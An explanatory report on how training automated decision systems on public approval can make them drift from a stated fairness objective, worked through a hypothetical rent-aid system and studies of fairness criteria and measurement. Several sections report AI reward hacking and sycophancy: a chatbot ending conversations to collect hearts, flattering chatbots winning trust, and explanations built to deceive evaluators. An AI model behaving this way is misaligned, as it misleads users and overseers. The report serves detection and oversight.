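# Systems Rewarded for Public Approval: Drift from a Stated Fairness Objective and How Operators Can Detect It

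## The stated objective, the approval reward, and what counts as drift

Automated systems help make decisions about loans, hiring, medical triage and public benefits. The agency or company that runs such a system (its operator) may publicly commit it to a standard of fairness, but then train or adjust it on approval, measured by how highly people rate its decisions, how much they say they trust it, or how seldom staff overrule it. Training on approval tends to make the system fairer if fairer decisions earn more approval than less fair ones, and to pull it away from the stated standard if they earn less.

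The clearest formal support for this comes from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). The paper examines why language models agree more often with users' false beliefs after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of training on human preferences. It proves that whether a behaviour increases or decreases depends on how it varies with reward in the model before that training starts.

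In this report, a stated fairness objective is the fairness criterion the operator has publicly committed the system to, with a measure and a tolerance. There are several possible criteria, and they can conflict. An approval reward is any training or tuning signal built from people's ratings, votes, trust scores or acceptance of decisions.

### The rent-aid system

Suppose a city runs a system that awards rent aid. Each month 8,000 households in group A and 2,000 in group B apply, and half of the applicants in each group are in need. The city can fund 4,000 grants, and the system gives all of them to households in need, so its only possible mistake is to refuse a household in need. The missed-need rate is the share of households in need that it refuses.

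| At launch, per month | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Households in need | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Grants | 3,200 | 800 | 4,000 |
| In need but refused | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Missed-need rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The stated objective is that the two groups' missed-need rates differ by no more than 3 percentage points.

Three points sounds roomy, but it isn't. Each grant that moves from a B household to an A household lowers A's rate by 0.025 points and raises B's by 0.1, so the gap grows by 0.125. After 24 such moves the rates stand at 19.4% and 22.4%, exactly at the limit, and the 25th breaks the objective. That is 25 grants out of 4,000. Meanwhile the city still refuses 1,000 households in need, the same as before, so anyone who watches only the overall rate sees 20% throughout. (Moving 25 grants the other way breaks the objective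 too.)

### Rewards and optimisation pressure

A reward is a number assigned to something a system did, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them according to its reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

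People can't rate every output, so developers often put a second model in between. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, separates the two steps. People compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the main system to raise the predicted score, with a penalty for straying from its starting behaviour. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, training looks for the behaviour $\pi$ that maximises

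$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting behaviour, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The number $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure: how strongly training favours high-reward behaviour over what the system did at the start.

To compute the solution by hand, one multiplies each output's old probability by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If the rent-aid system starts out choosing equally often between two ways of sharing out the month's grants, and one of them earns one more unit of reward, the system will choose that one 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 95% of the time with $\beta = 3$. The reward is the same in both cases, and only the pressure differs. An operator can also apply pressure without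 retraining by having the system produce several candidates and keeping the one with the highest score, and the pressure increases with the number of candidates.

The result on direction holds for any bounded measure of behaviour. The gap in missed-need rates is such a measure if we treat the month's list of applicants as the input and the whole allocation as the output, so the mathematics also applies to rent aid. The experiments don't carry over, because they cover only language models, and real training only approximates the formula. One consequence of the result is that pressure "can amplify but does not create" a bias, as Shapira and colleagues write, so an operator who finds a growing bias should look for its source in the reward.

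None of this requires the system to want approval. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the criterion used in training, the instruction given at deployment, and the objective that describes what the system does in use. For rent aid, these could be the approval score, the 3-point rule, and the pattern the grants actually follow. Operators can't assume that any two of these agree without checking.

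### Goodhart's law

The city wants grants to reach households in need at equal rates, but it rewards approval as a stand-in because approval is easy to collect and seems related to that goal. The standard warning against this comes from a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, which appears in *Embedded Agency* (2019): a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone starts using it for control. The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

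*Embedded Agency* lists four ways a measure can fail, drawn from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

- In the regressional case the measure and the goal are only imperfectly correlated. A coach who picks basketball players on height alone gets a tall team and a mediocre one.
- In the extremal case the correlation was real over the ordinary range, and optimisation has left that range. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a typical course for large models: early in training a high reward goes with real quality, and later superficial features dominate the score.
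- In the causal case something else produces both the measure and the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long and good, so a reward model may learn to score length, and training then yields longer answers that are no better. Rent aid could have its own version if easy cases get decisions that are both quick and correct, and households reward the quickness.
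- In the adversarial case someone, or the system itself, manipulates the measure. A campaign to flood the city's survey with five-star ratings would count.

Calling this a law overstates it, though. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, the goal plus a discrepancy, and ask what happens to $G$ as selection pushes $M$ higher. They distinguish four outcomes. When there is no Goodhart effect, the measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. In the benign case, the measure stops distinguishing good from better among the top scorers, but the goal keeps rising. In the weak case, the goal stalls short of its maximum, and in the strong case, it falls to its minimum.

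Much depends on how often extreme discrepancies occur. If $G$ and $\xi$ both follow bell curves, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy does, then for a high threshold $m$

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m.$$

With $a = 4$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, each further unit of the measure yields about 0.8 of a unit of the goal, which most operators would accept. The measure becomes a poor guide when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that huge values are far more common than under a bell curve. An enormous score is then more likely to reflect an extreme discrepancy than an outstanding decision. In the example Majka and El-Mhamdi construct, large discrepancies also go with low values of the goal, and optimizing the measure drives the goal to its lowest possible value. An approval reward might behave like this if a few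 decisions attract praise far out of proportion to their merit.

These results describe a limit that no rent-aid office will reach, so they are more useful for identifying risks than for forecasting. Gans finds a similar split in a different way: training on a reward that matches true quality improves results, while training on one that also rewards an irrelevant feature can amplify the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi add that in real settings nobody observes the goal or the discrepancy directly. A fairness objective is easier to check than most goals, because the city can find out how many refused households were in need if it pays to check.

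### Three routes from approval to behaviour

The most direct way to reward a system for approval is to train it automatically on user ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart that users of its chatbot can leave on a reply, which about 0.1% of replies receive. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to that prediction. The weight was zero, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. The helpfulness score, which came from a separate reward model, fell by 4% and 16%. With the 0.3 weight, the chatbot also began ending conversations needlessly, because users tend to leave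 hearts when they say goodbye. All these figures are Meta's own.

Helpfulness fell even though it was generally positively correlated with hearts, which complicates the short answer at the start. Han and colleagues explain that training for hearts took effort away from training for helpfulness. An approval reward can therefore do harm by crowding out the reward that was serving the objective, even where approval and the objective broadly agree. This may be the more likely problem for a city that trains its rent-aid system on both fairness and approval.

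An operator can also leave approval out of training but use it to choose between versions, by building several, showing them to users and releasing the one they like best. This is the keep-the-best-candidate procedure applied to whole systems, and the pressure grows with every version the operator tries. Han and colleagues proposed using their heart-predicting model in roughly this way. Across ten earlier versions, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts after release, so they suggested blocking releases that scored badly, though only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. OpenAI used approval both in training and in choosing what to release for the ChatGPT update of April 2025. It added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and it relied on favourable user tests in deciding to launch.

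The third route needs no machine learning. Staff see complaints, poor trust scores or a high override rate (the share of the system's recommendations that a human decision-maker rejects), and they edit the rules until the numbers improve. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2021) describes something close to this in United States immigration enforcement, where officers' dissent from a risk-scoring tool informed later, more punitive versions of its scoring rules. Using a points table on paper does not prevent drift. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that the strong form of the law may apply to essentially any algorithm, learned or not, deployed in a complex environment that the algorithm itself changes.

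The routes by which approval influences a system leave different traces. Automatic training has a weight recorded in a configuration file. A choice between versions shows up in launch records if they include the rejected candidates. Hand editing can leave almost no record, and an operator who relies on it can sincerely say that the system doesn't train on approval.

### What counts as drift

Drift is a lasting change in the system's decisions that moves them away from the stated objective. A single month in which B households happened to be unlucky doesn't count. Drift can begin well before a breach. If ten grants a month move from B to A and stay there, the system has drifted, even though the gap is only 1.25 points and the city is still keeping its promise.

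A system can fail to meet its objective without drifting. This would be true of the rent-aid system if it had refused 19% of the households in need in A and 24% of those in B from its first month, and the gap were still 5 points a year later. Removing an approval reward added during that year would not close the gap. A failing system can also drift, for example if the gap grows from 5 points to 8.

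An open change to the objective is not drift either. Gans notes that fairness criteria vary between jurisdictions and organisations, and that people often revise them as evidence or norms change, so a permanently fixed objective would be a poor ideal. Re-specification is an openly recorded change to the stated objective or to the reward that serves it. The recorded date determines which objective applies to a decision. If the city discovers a 5-point gap in June and announces a 6-point tolerance from July, decisions from July on comply with the new objective, but those made up to June still breached the old one. If the city widens the tolerance without telling anyone, its decisions are still judged against the old objective.

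Approval-driven drift is drift that would not have happened without the approval reward. A rising gap alone can't establish this, even if it begins the month after the city starts using ratings, because the applicants, the forms or the rents may also have changed. To help separate these causes, operators can run a reference version, a frozen copy of the system as the city approved it at launch, on the same applications as the live system. If both show the gap, the cause is probably a change in who is applying or what they submit. If only the live system shows it, the cause is some change made since launch, but not necessarily the approval reward.

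To attribute the gap to the approval reward, the city needs a third system with every later update except that reward. Meta's zero-weight version served this purpose, so the fall in helpfulness is evidence about the effect of rewarding hearts, not the engineers' other changes in that period. A city that picks versions by user tests can get fairly close to this comparison by asking which version it would have released on the fairness figures alone. When staff edit rules by hand, the city can't run this comparison because it can't repeat the same year in the same office with the complaints hidden. It has to rely on records of who asked for each change and why.

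## Writing the fairness objective so that a departure can be measured

Nobody can detect drift from an objective so vague that no outcome would clearly violate it. Suppose the city had promised only to distribute rent aid fairly, and a year later group A gets 100 grants a month that used to go to group B. The missed-need rates are now 17.5% in A and 30% in B. An official could still truthfully say that every grant goes to a household in need, that the city refuses no more households in need than it did at launch, and that group B submits 20% of the applications and gets 17.5% of the grants. People use "fair" in all of these ways, so nobody could show that the city had broken its promise.

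*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes how someone can deliberately try several fairness measures and report only the one that gives the answer they want. Meding and Hagendorff trained a model on a medical survey to predict how much care patients would use, then compared its results for Black and white patients on 12 measures. Four pointed to bias against white patients and eight to bias against Black patients. Even an operator acting in good faith can come to prefer the flattering measure if they look at the results before choosing one.

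### What "fair" can mean

The simplest criterion is equal selection rates, meaning that the same share of each group's applicants gets a grant. The city can compute this from its own records without knowing who was in need. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) notes that the criterion suits hiring and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions. But it is a weak safeguard for aid. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a study of housing for homeless people in Los Angeles, points out that a policy could satisfy it while favouring the least vulnerable people in every group.

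Equal error rates mean that people in the same situation run the same risk of a mistake, whatever their group. The missed-need rate, more generally called the false-negative rate, is the share of households in need that the city refuses. The false-positive rate is the share of households not in need that get a grant. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalising both rates, or only the chance that a deserving case succeeds, which they called equal opportunity. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) sets out one advantage of this approach, which is that a perfectly accurate system always passes. Such a system would fail a test of equal selection rates whenever the groups differed in need.

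The rent-aid objective is equal opportunity with a tolerance. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues chose the same criterion for a model that ranks tenants facing eviction in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, because the county's rental assistance was scarce (*Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, 2024).

Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of grants that go to households in need. Equal precision appeals to people who want a decision to mean the same thing for everyone. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) argue for calibration, a closely related criterion that requires a score of 60% to mean a 60% chance in every group. Without calibration, caseworkers have a reason to interpret the same score differently for different groups.

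Allocation by need means that households with equally severe need have equal chances of getting help. Jo and colleagues express this as equal rates among people with the same need score, which in Los Angeles ran from 0 to 17. A city that cares about severity may prefer this criterion to the missed-need rate, which doesn't distinguish a family facing eviction tomorrow from one slightly behind on rent. But the criterion depends on a score that measures need equally well in each group, and it doesn't guarantee equal results afterwards. Black people in Los Angeles received housing at the same rate as white people, yet returned to homelessness more often than any other group. Jo and colleagues prove that fair allocation and fair outcomes usually can't both hold.

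At launch, the rent-aid system has equal selection rates, error rates and precision. Once 100 grants have moved, the measures diverge.

| After 100 grants move from B to A | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 41.25% | 35% | 6.25 points |
| Missed-need rate | 17.5% | 30% | 12.5 points |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

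The city could move 799 of B's 800 grants to A and precision would still be 100% in both groups, because precision doesn't count refusals of households in need. An operator has to choose a measure that responds to the harm an approval reward might do, such as these refusals.

### Why the criteria conflict

The rent-aid system can satisfy several criteria at once because its two groups have equal need and it never gives a wrongful grant. When groups differ in need and the system makes mistakes, something has to give. Chouldechova's identity shows why:

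$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR}),$$

where $p$ is the share of the group in need, FPR is the false-positive rate and FNR the missed-need rate. It is just counting. A share $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group is in need and gets a grant. Multiplying by $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ gives the wrongful grants that come with those, and dividing by $1-p$ expresses them as a share of the households not in need.

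Suppose a different aid office has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. In the first group, 50% need aid, and in the second, 30% do. The office has a missed-need rate of 20% and a precision of 80% in both groups.

| | Need 50% | Need 30% |
|---|---|---|
| In need | 500 | 300 |
| In need and granted | 400 | 240 |
| All grants, at 80% precision | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongful grants | 100 | 60 |
| Not in need | 500 | 700 |
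| False-positive rate | 20% | 8.6% |

A household that doesn't need the money is more than twice as likely to get it in the first group as in the second. The office can't fix this without giving up something else. If it raises the second group's false-positive rate to 20% and keeps the missed-need rate where it is, that group gets 140 wrongful grants and its precision falls to 63%. If it equalises selection rates by giving each group 400 grants, at least 100 households in need in the first group go without, and at least 100 of the second group's grants are wrongful because only 300 of its households are in need.

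This was the issue in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a high-risk score as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk score was equally accurate for both groups, and both were right. In the Florida data at issue, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova showed that when the rates differ that much, a score that is equally accurate in this sense must have different error rates for the two groups.

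Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. Scores can be calibrated and also have equal group averages among people with the same true outcome only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal rates of the outcome. This holds however the scores are produced, so handing the decisions back to caseworkers would not avoid the conflict.

Adding more criteria doesn't settle the matter either. Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite checklist can certify a system as fair. If the two groups' data differ at all, a system can pass every test on the list exactly and still fail another, even when need is equal. The theorem is a good argument for promising a named measure instead of "fairness". I wouldn't read it as an argument against measuring, since the failed test might be one nobody has any reason to care about.

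Amsterdam had to make this choice for Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Being selected is a burden, so the city worried about wrongful flags. The figures below, from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, describe the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
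| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The gap is 4 points on the second measure and 18 on the third, and on the fourth Dutch applicants fare worse. The city chose the second because it saw the harm as investigating people without cause and wanted to spread that burden evenly. It adjusted the model's training data to close the gap by nationality, then ran a live pilot in 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men. Investigations also rose, although the city had aimed to reduce them, and it dropped the project. The model's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register describes the test much more loosely, as whether the new way of working "is better for Amsterdam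 citizens", and the pilot's results might not have settled that question.

### How much difference to tolerate

No real system produces exactly equal rates, so an objective needs a tolerance. A tolerance also softens the conflict between criteria. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners are often content with differences of 2, 5 or even 10 points, and ask how many systems then become possible. For the two error rates and overall accuracy they derive a formula. If need differs by $d$ between the groups and every measure may differ by up to $\gamma$, the share of all combinations of error rates that remains possible is

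$$\frac{4\gamma}{d} - \frac{4\gamma^2}{d^2}.$$

With need at 50% and 30%, that comes to 75% for a 5-point tolerance and 51% for a 3-point one. Many of those combinations describe terrible systems, so the percentages measure only how much freedom each tolerance leaves.

Precision is harder to handle, but the aid office could bring every gap within 5 points by improving its precision to 88% in the first group and 83% in the second. With the missed-need rate still 20% in both, the false-positive rates become 10.9% and 7.0%. This requires better targeting as well as a tolerance, which is consistent with a second theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues: as the permitted differences shrink towards zero, the system must approach perfect prediction or the groups must approach equal need. With a 5-point tolerance, the office can still be some way from both.

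However, a city that widens its tolerance so that it can claim several kinds of fairness also lets an approval reward shift more grants without a breach. In the rent-aid system, a tolerance of 5 points would let 40 grants a month move from B to A, and 10 points would let 80 move, a tenth of everything B receives.

The objective should also say which direction matters and whether the limit is a difference or a ratio. Vajiac and colleagues wanted their model to find a larger share of the Black residents who would become homeless than of the white residents who would, because Black people made up 14% of the county's population but 60% of those who became homeless. Their two best models had ratios of 1.34 and 1.14, which they counted as a success. For women compared with men, the ratios were 0.9 and 0.87. They described this as slightly under-serving women and left the matter to the allocation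 process. Without a limit set beforehand, whether 0.9 is a breach is a matter of opinion. In the rent-aid system, a ratio of 0.9 between the shares of needy households served would mean about 65 moved grants and a gap of 8 percentage points.

### Groups, period and who judges need

An objective protects only the groups it names. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged by Amsterdam's model, and that gap widened when the city adjusted the model by nationality. But naming more groups can make the objective harder to meet. Bell and colleagues show that splitting people by race and sex together produces differences in need at least as large as splitting by either alone, which makes it harder to meet several criteria at once. Testing many groups can also hide a real gap. In the medical data, Meding and Hagendorff found a 12-point gap by race in equal opportunity,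 with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 23.8 points. After they corrected for testing 134 characteristics, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They recommend choosing the groups and the measure before looking at the data, and ideally registering both publicly. The same record can also include who is allowed to change them.

The measurement period matters because gaps in opposite directions can cancel. If 48 grants a month moved from B to A for half a year and the same number moved the other way for the next half, the city would miss its objective by 3 points every month but report a yearly gap of zero. Over very short periods, chance alone can produce a gap because few cases have been checked.

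Then somebody has to define who was in need. Allegheny County's model uses contact with homelessness services within the following 12 months, a window long enough to include a winter, when more homeless people use shelters. A definition like this is concrete, but the city wouldn't learn about January's gap until the following January, after another year of training on approval. It also misses people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas. Aid can distort the measure too, because a family that keeps its home thanks to a grant later looks the same as a family that never needed one.

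Human judgement is faster and has its own weaknesses. Amsterdam admitted that its staff's decisions about which applications to investigate were open to interpretation. Errors in the record do most damage when they affect one group more than another. Chouldechova raises this worry about COMPAS, since the data show only the offenders whom the police caught. For rent aid, I'd have trained reviewers judge need from the file as it stood on the day of application, without seeing the system's decision. They should not be the staff whose overrides feed the reward, and they should not consider satisfaction. Perceived fairness may be worth measuring too, but if it is part of the definition of need, the effects of rewarding approval will be checked against a standard that itself depends on approval.

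### Freezing the reference version

Operators can only freeze the reference version at launch, and they can easily miss that chance. During Amsterdam's pilot, the model completely replaced the old process, so the city had no parallel process to compare it with. When the city later re-ran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it couldn't reproduce the original split between training and test data.

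Allegheny County shows that running two systems on the same people is practical. In September 2022 the team had its model list the 100 tenants at highest risk while the county kept allocating aid as before. Over the next year 22 of those tenants used homelessness services, and 17 of the 22 had neither asked for aid nor received it. A city watching for drift would let its current system allocate aid and run the frozen one alongside it without using its output.

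Along with the model file, the city needs to keep each application's data as they were at the time of decision, the code that prepares the data, and the rule that turns scores into 4,000 grants. A reference version run on today's database would use information that nobody had when the decision was made. Vajiac and colleagues found, for example, that one of their best predictors of homelessness was whether a tenant's age was missing from the original records and had been filled in by estimate. The county's database overwrote old entries, so a recorded age could simply mean that the person had used social services since the date of the prediction. The city should keep these records even if the launch version was unfair, because they are used to measure change since launch, while fairness is judged against the written objective.

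### The need nobody sees

The missed-need rate depends on how many refused households were in need. The city can follow up its 4,000 grants, but all it knows about the other 6,000 households, 4,800 in A and 1,200 in B, is that it refused them. A group's missed-need rate would be zero if none of its refused households were in need and 60% if all of them were. Without further checks, the gap could be anything from 60 points against B to 60 points against A.

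Researchers call this missing-outcome problem selective labels. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017, but medicine had long known it as verification bias, which arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients they chose to test. The standard example is bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date if released. Accuracy figures based only on released defendants can therefore be too high, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that this may happen where accuracy matters most, among people who were jailed but would not have reoffended.

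The criteria need different amounts of this missing information. Selection rates need none, and precision needs outcomes only for households that got grants. Amsterdam's chosen measure needed outcomes only for flagged applications, which its experts re-investigated. An operator may be tempted to pick whichever measure its existing data supports. For rent aid, that could be precision, which would stay at 100% while group B lost nearly all its grants.

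The city could try to estimate need among refused households with a second model, an approach that *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes. But every grant here went to a household in need, so a model trained only on grants would predict that every household is in need. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a small, similar case where the decision-maker sees only successful outcomes, and fitting the model to them pushes its one parameter to the maximum.

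So the city has to check a random sample of refusals, because the households that complain may differ from those that give up. At launch, reviewers would find that one in six refused households in each group was in need. With the gap at its 3-point limit, they would find 16.2% in A and 18.3% in B, so they would need to detect a difference of only about two points.

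## What approval, trust and override figures measure

The city has to pay trained reviewers to check refusals. Approval ratings, trust scores and override rates cost much less, and many offices already collect them. All three depend to some extent on unfairness, but they also depend on whether people got what they asked for, who replied, how the operator explained the decision and how much time staff had. These other factors can easily matter more.

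### Approval and personal outcomes

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked people to rate the fairness of an algorithm that had apparently just made a decision about them. The 579 participants did small paid jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, and the decision was whether they earned a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. Everyone first read a description of the algorithm, with a table of its error rates by gender, age and race. In one version of the table, the rates were 6.4% for men and 6.3% for women, and in the other they were 2.6% and 10.7%. After passing a required quiz on the description, participants learned whether they had qualified. They thought the result reflected their work record, but the researchers had picked it at random.

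Participants who failed rated the algorithm 1.03 points lower on a seven-point scale than those who passed (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Participants who saw unequal error rates between groups rated it 0.40 points lower than those who saw equal ones (0.18 to 0.62). A participant's own result therefore affected the rating about two and a half times as much as unequal error rates did.

Failing could be a legitimate reason to rate the algorithm lower, since a worker with a good record who fails has some evidence that it makes mistakes. This may explain part of the effect but can't easily explain all of it, because people who had expected to fail also gave lower ratings when they failed.

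Ratings also depended on details unrelated to the errors. The unequal table lowered the algorithm's rating by about one point more when an outside company had built the algorithm than when the organisation's own computer scientists had. Bias lowered ratings by about half a point more when the organisation published how the algorithm worked, so an organisation with a biased algorithm got better ratings if it published nothing.

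Privacy may matter too. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people chose between giving resources to their group and keeping them. They gave the group 75% when others could see the choice and 30% when nobody could. People usually fill in satisfaction surveys alone, when self-interest is likely to count most.

The Mechanical Turk experiment probably makes ratings look more sensitive to bias than they would be in rent aid. Its participants could see the error rates and had passed a quiz about them, whereas a rent-aid applicant gets a letter with only their own result. Rent matters far more to most people than a qualification on a jobs website, so a refusal could also affect ratings more than it did in the experiment.

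### Survey non-response

In the experiment, failing also lowered ratings from women more than ratings from men, and ratings from people with postgraduate degrees least. The average rating can therefore change with the mix of people who answer, even if the system stays the same. In rent aid, such a change can hide a large shift in who gets help.

Suppose the city asks households whether they approve of its decisions. Among households in need, 90% of those with a grant approve, and 30% of those without one. In group A, 40% of households in need answer the survey, and in group B only 10% do, perhaps because the form comes by email or in one language. (Applicants who aren't in need can be left out of the sums, because the system refuses them all anyway and their answers don't change.)

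Now suppose 300 grants a month move from B to A.

| | At launch | After 300 grants move |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to A | 3,200 | 3,500 |
| Grants to B | 800 | 500 |
| Missed-need rate in A | 20% | 12.5% |
| Missed-need rate in B | 20% | 50% |
| Approval among A households in need | 78% | 82.5% |
| Approval among B households in need | 78% | 60% |
| Approval among all households in need | 78% | 78% |
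| Measured approval | 78% | 81.2% |

The city gets answers from 1,600 households in A and 100 in B. At launch, 1,248 households in A and 78 in B approve, for a total of 1,326 out of 1,700. After the move, 1,320 in A and 60 in B approve, for a total of 1,380. The gap in missed-need rates is now 37.5 points, against a promised maximum of 3, but the city can report that approval has risen by more than 3 points.

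A grant raises a household's chance of approving by 60 percentage points. Moving one from B to A therefore adds $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ approving answers in A, on average, and removes $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$ in B. For $n$ grants and response rates $r_A$ and $r_B$, the change in the number of approving answers is

$$0.6\,n\,(r_A - r_B).$$

With 300 grants this comes to 54. The direction depends on which group has the higher response rate. If that were B, measured approval would rise when grants moved to B, which could also violate the objective.

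Getting everyone to answer, or successfully correcting for non-response, would remove the advantage of favouring A, but the problem still wouldn't show in the overall figure. Approval among all households in need is 78% before and after, because 4,000 grants please the same number of households whoever receives them. As long as people judge only their own result, overall approval is the same whether the grants are split evenly or very unevenly.

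Separate figures for each group would show this change, since approval in B falls from 78% to 60%. But a smaller breach would be hard to see. Moving 25 grants is enough to break the objective, yet it lowers approval in B by only 1.5 points, and the margin of error with 100 answers is about 8 points. Overall measured approval rises by about a quarter of a point, which nobody would notice in a monthly report.

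### Trust without trustworthiness

People may trust a system more simply because it agrees with them. This could affect the results of trust surveys, even though their questions about reliability and honesty sound closer to what an operator wants to know than whether people liked a decision. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement increases trust in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

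In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's conduct as justified and another to treat it as unjustified. Participants rated the flattering version 8% higher on performance trust (qualities such as dependability and capability) and 9% higher on moral trust (truthfulness and integrity). They were also 13% more inclined to use it again. Yet after using it, they were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

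In the other two experiments, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The flattering reply contradicted that judgement but still earned more trust.

It isn't clear that people noticed the flattery. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", though "often" may be too strong. In the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found mentions of objectivity in 7% of participants' written reflections on live conversations with the flattering version and 8% of those on the other version, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most people didn't mention objectivity, so the count can't establish what they believed, but it gives no sign that they saw the flattering version as less objective.

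The comparison chatbot weakens the design because it disapproved of the user instead of staying neutral. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from people's dislike of criticism rather than their liking for praise. This distinction may not matter much for a rent-aid office, since most of its letters contain bad news.

The label on a message can also change how much people trust it. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave participants identical replies and told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. The human label raised moral trust by about 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 7, while flattery raised it by about 0.7. People who thought they were reading an AI's reply trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much. So people who give a system a low trust score may not treat its output with caution.

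*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. In its experiment, which had 1,500 participants and covered 30 kinds of decision, the AI's advice was measurably flattering but on average moved people away from their initial leanings. Participants did not prefer more flattery. The two studies may disagree because their tasks differed. Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts, in which the user's own behaviour was at issue, while Schwardmann covered a wide range of choices from economics and the social sciences. Neither experiment involved decisions about benefits, so it would be a mistake to assume that flattery always increases trust.

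An operator can also raise trust by changing how it explains the system, without changing any decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed this with a model that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which facts such a model should and shouldn't use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous time in jail and missed court dates. They then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted.

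Next they wrote three simplified explanations of the model, each matching at least 97% of its predictions. In the main study, 41 of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender included | Jail and missed court dates included | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
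| The actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| An explanation | No | No | 70% |
| An explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Each row covers only about ten students, so these percentages are rough, but a difference of nearly 80 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The misleading explanations could be so accurate because other facts in the data were correlated with race and gender. A set of rules that leaves out race can therefore make almost the same predictions as one that uses it. The students were also warned that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently deterred few of them.

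Rent aid could have the same problem. A refusal letter might cite income and length of tenancy, and those reasons might fit 98 out of 100 decisions even if the system was relying on something closely tied to group membership. If the city tested several letters and kept the one with the highest trust score, it could end up with the most misleading one without changing how it allocated grants.

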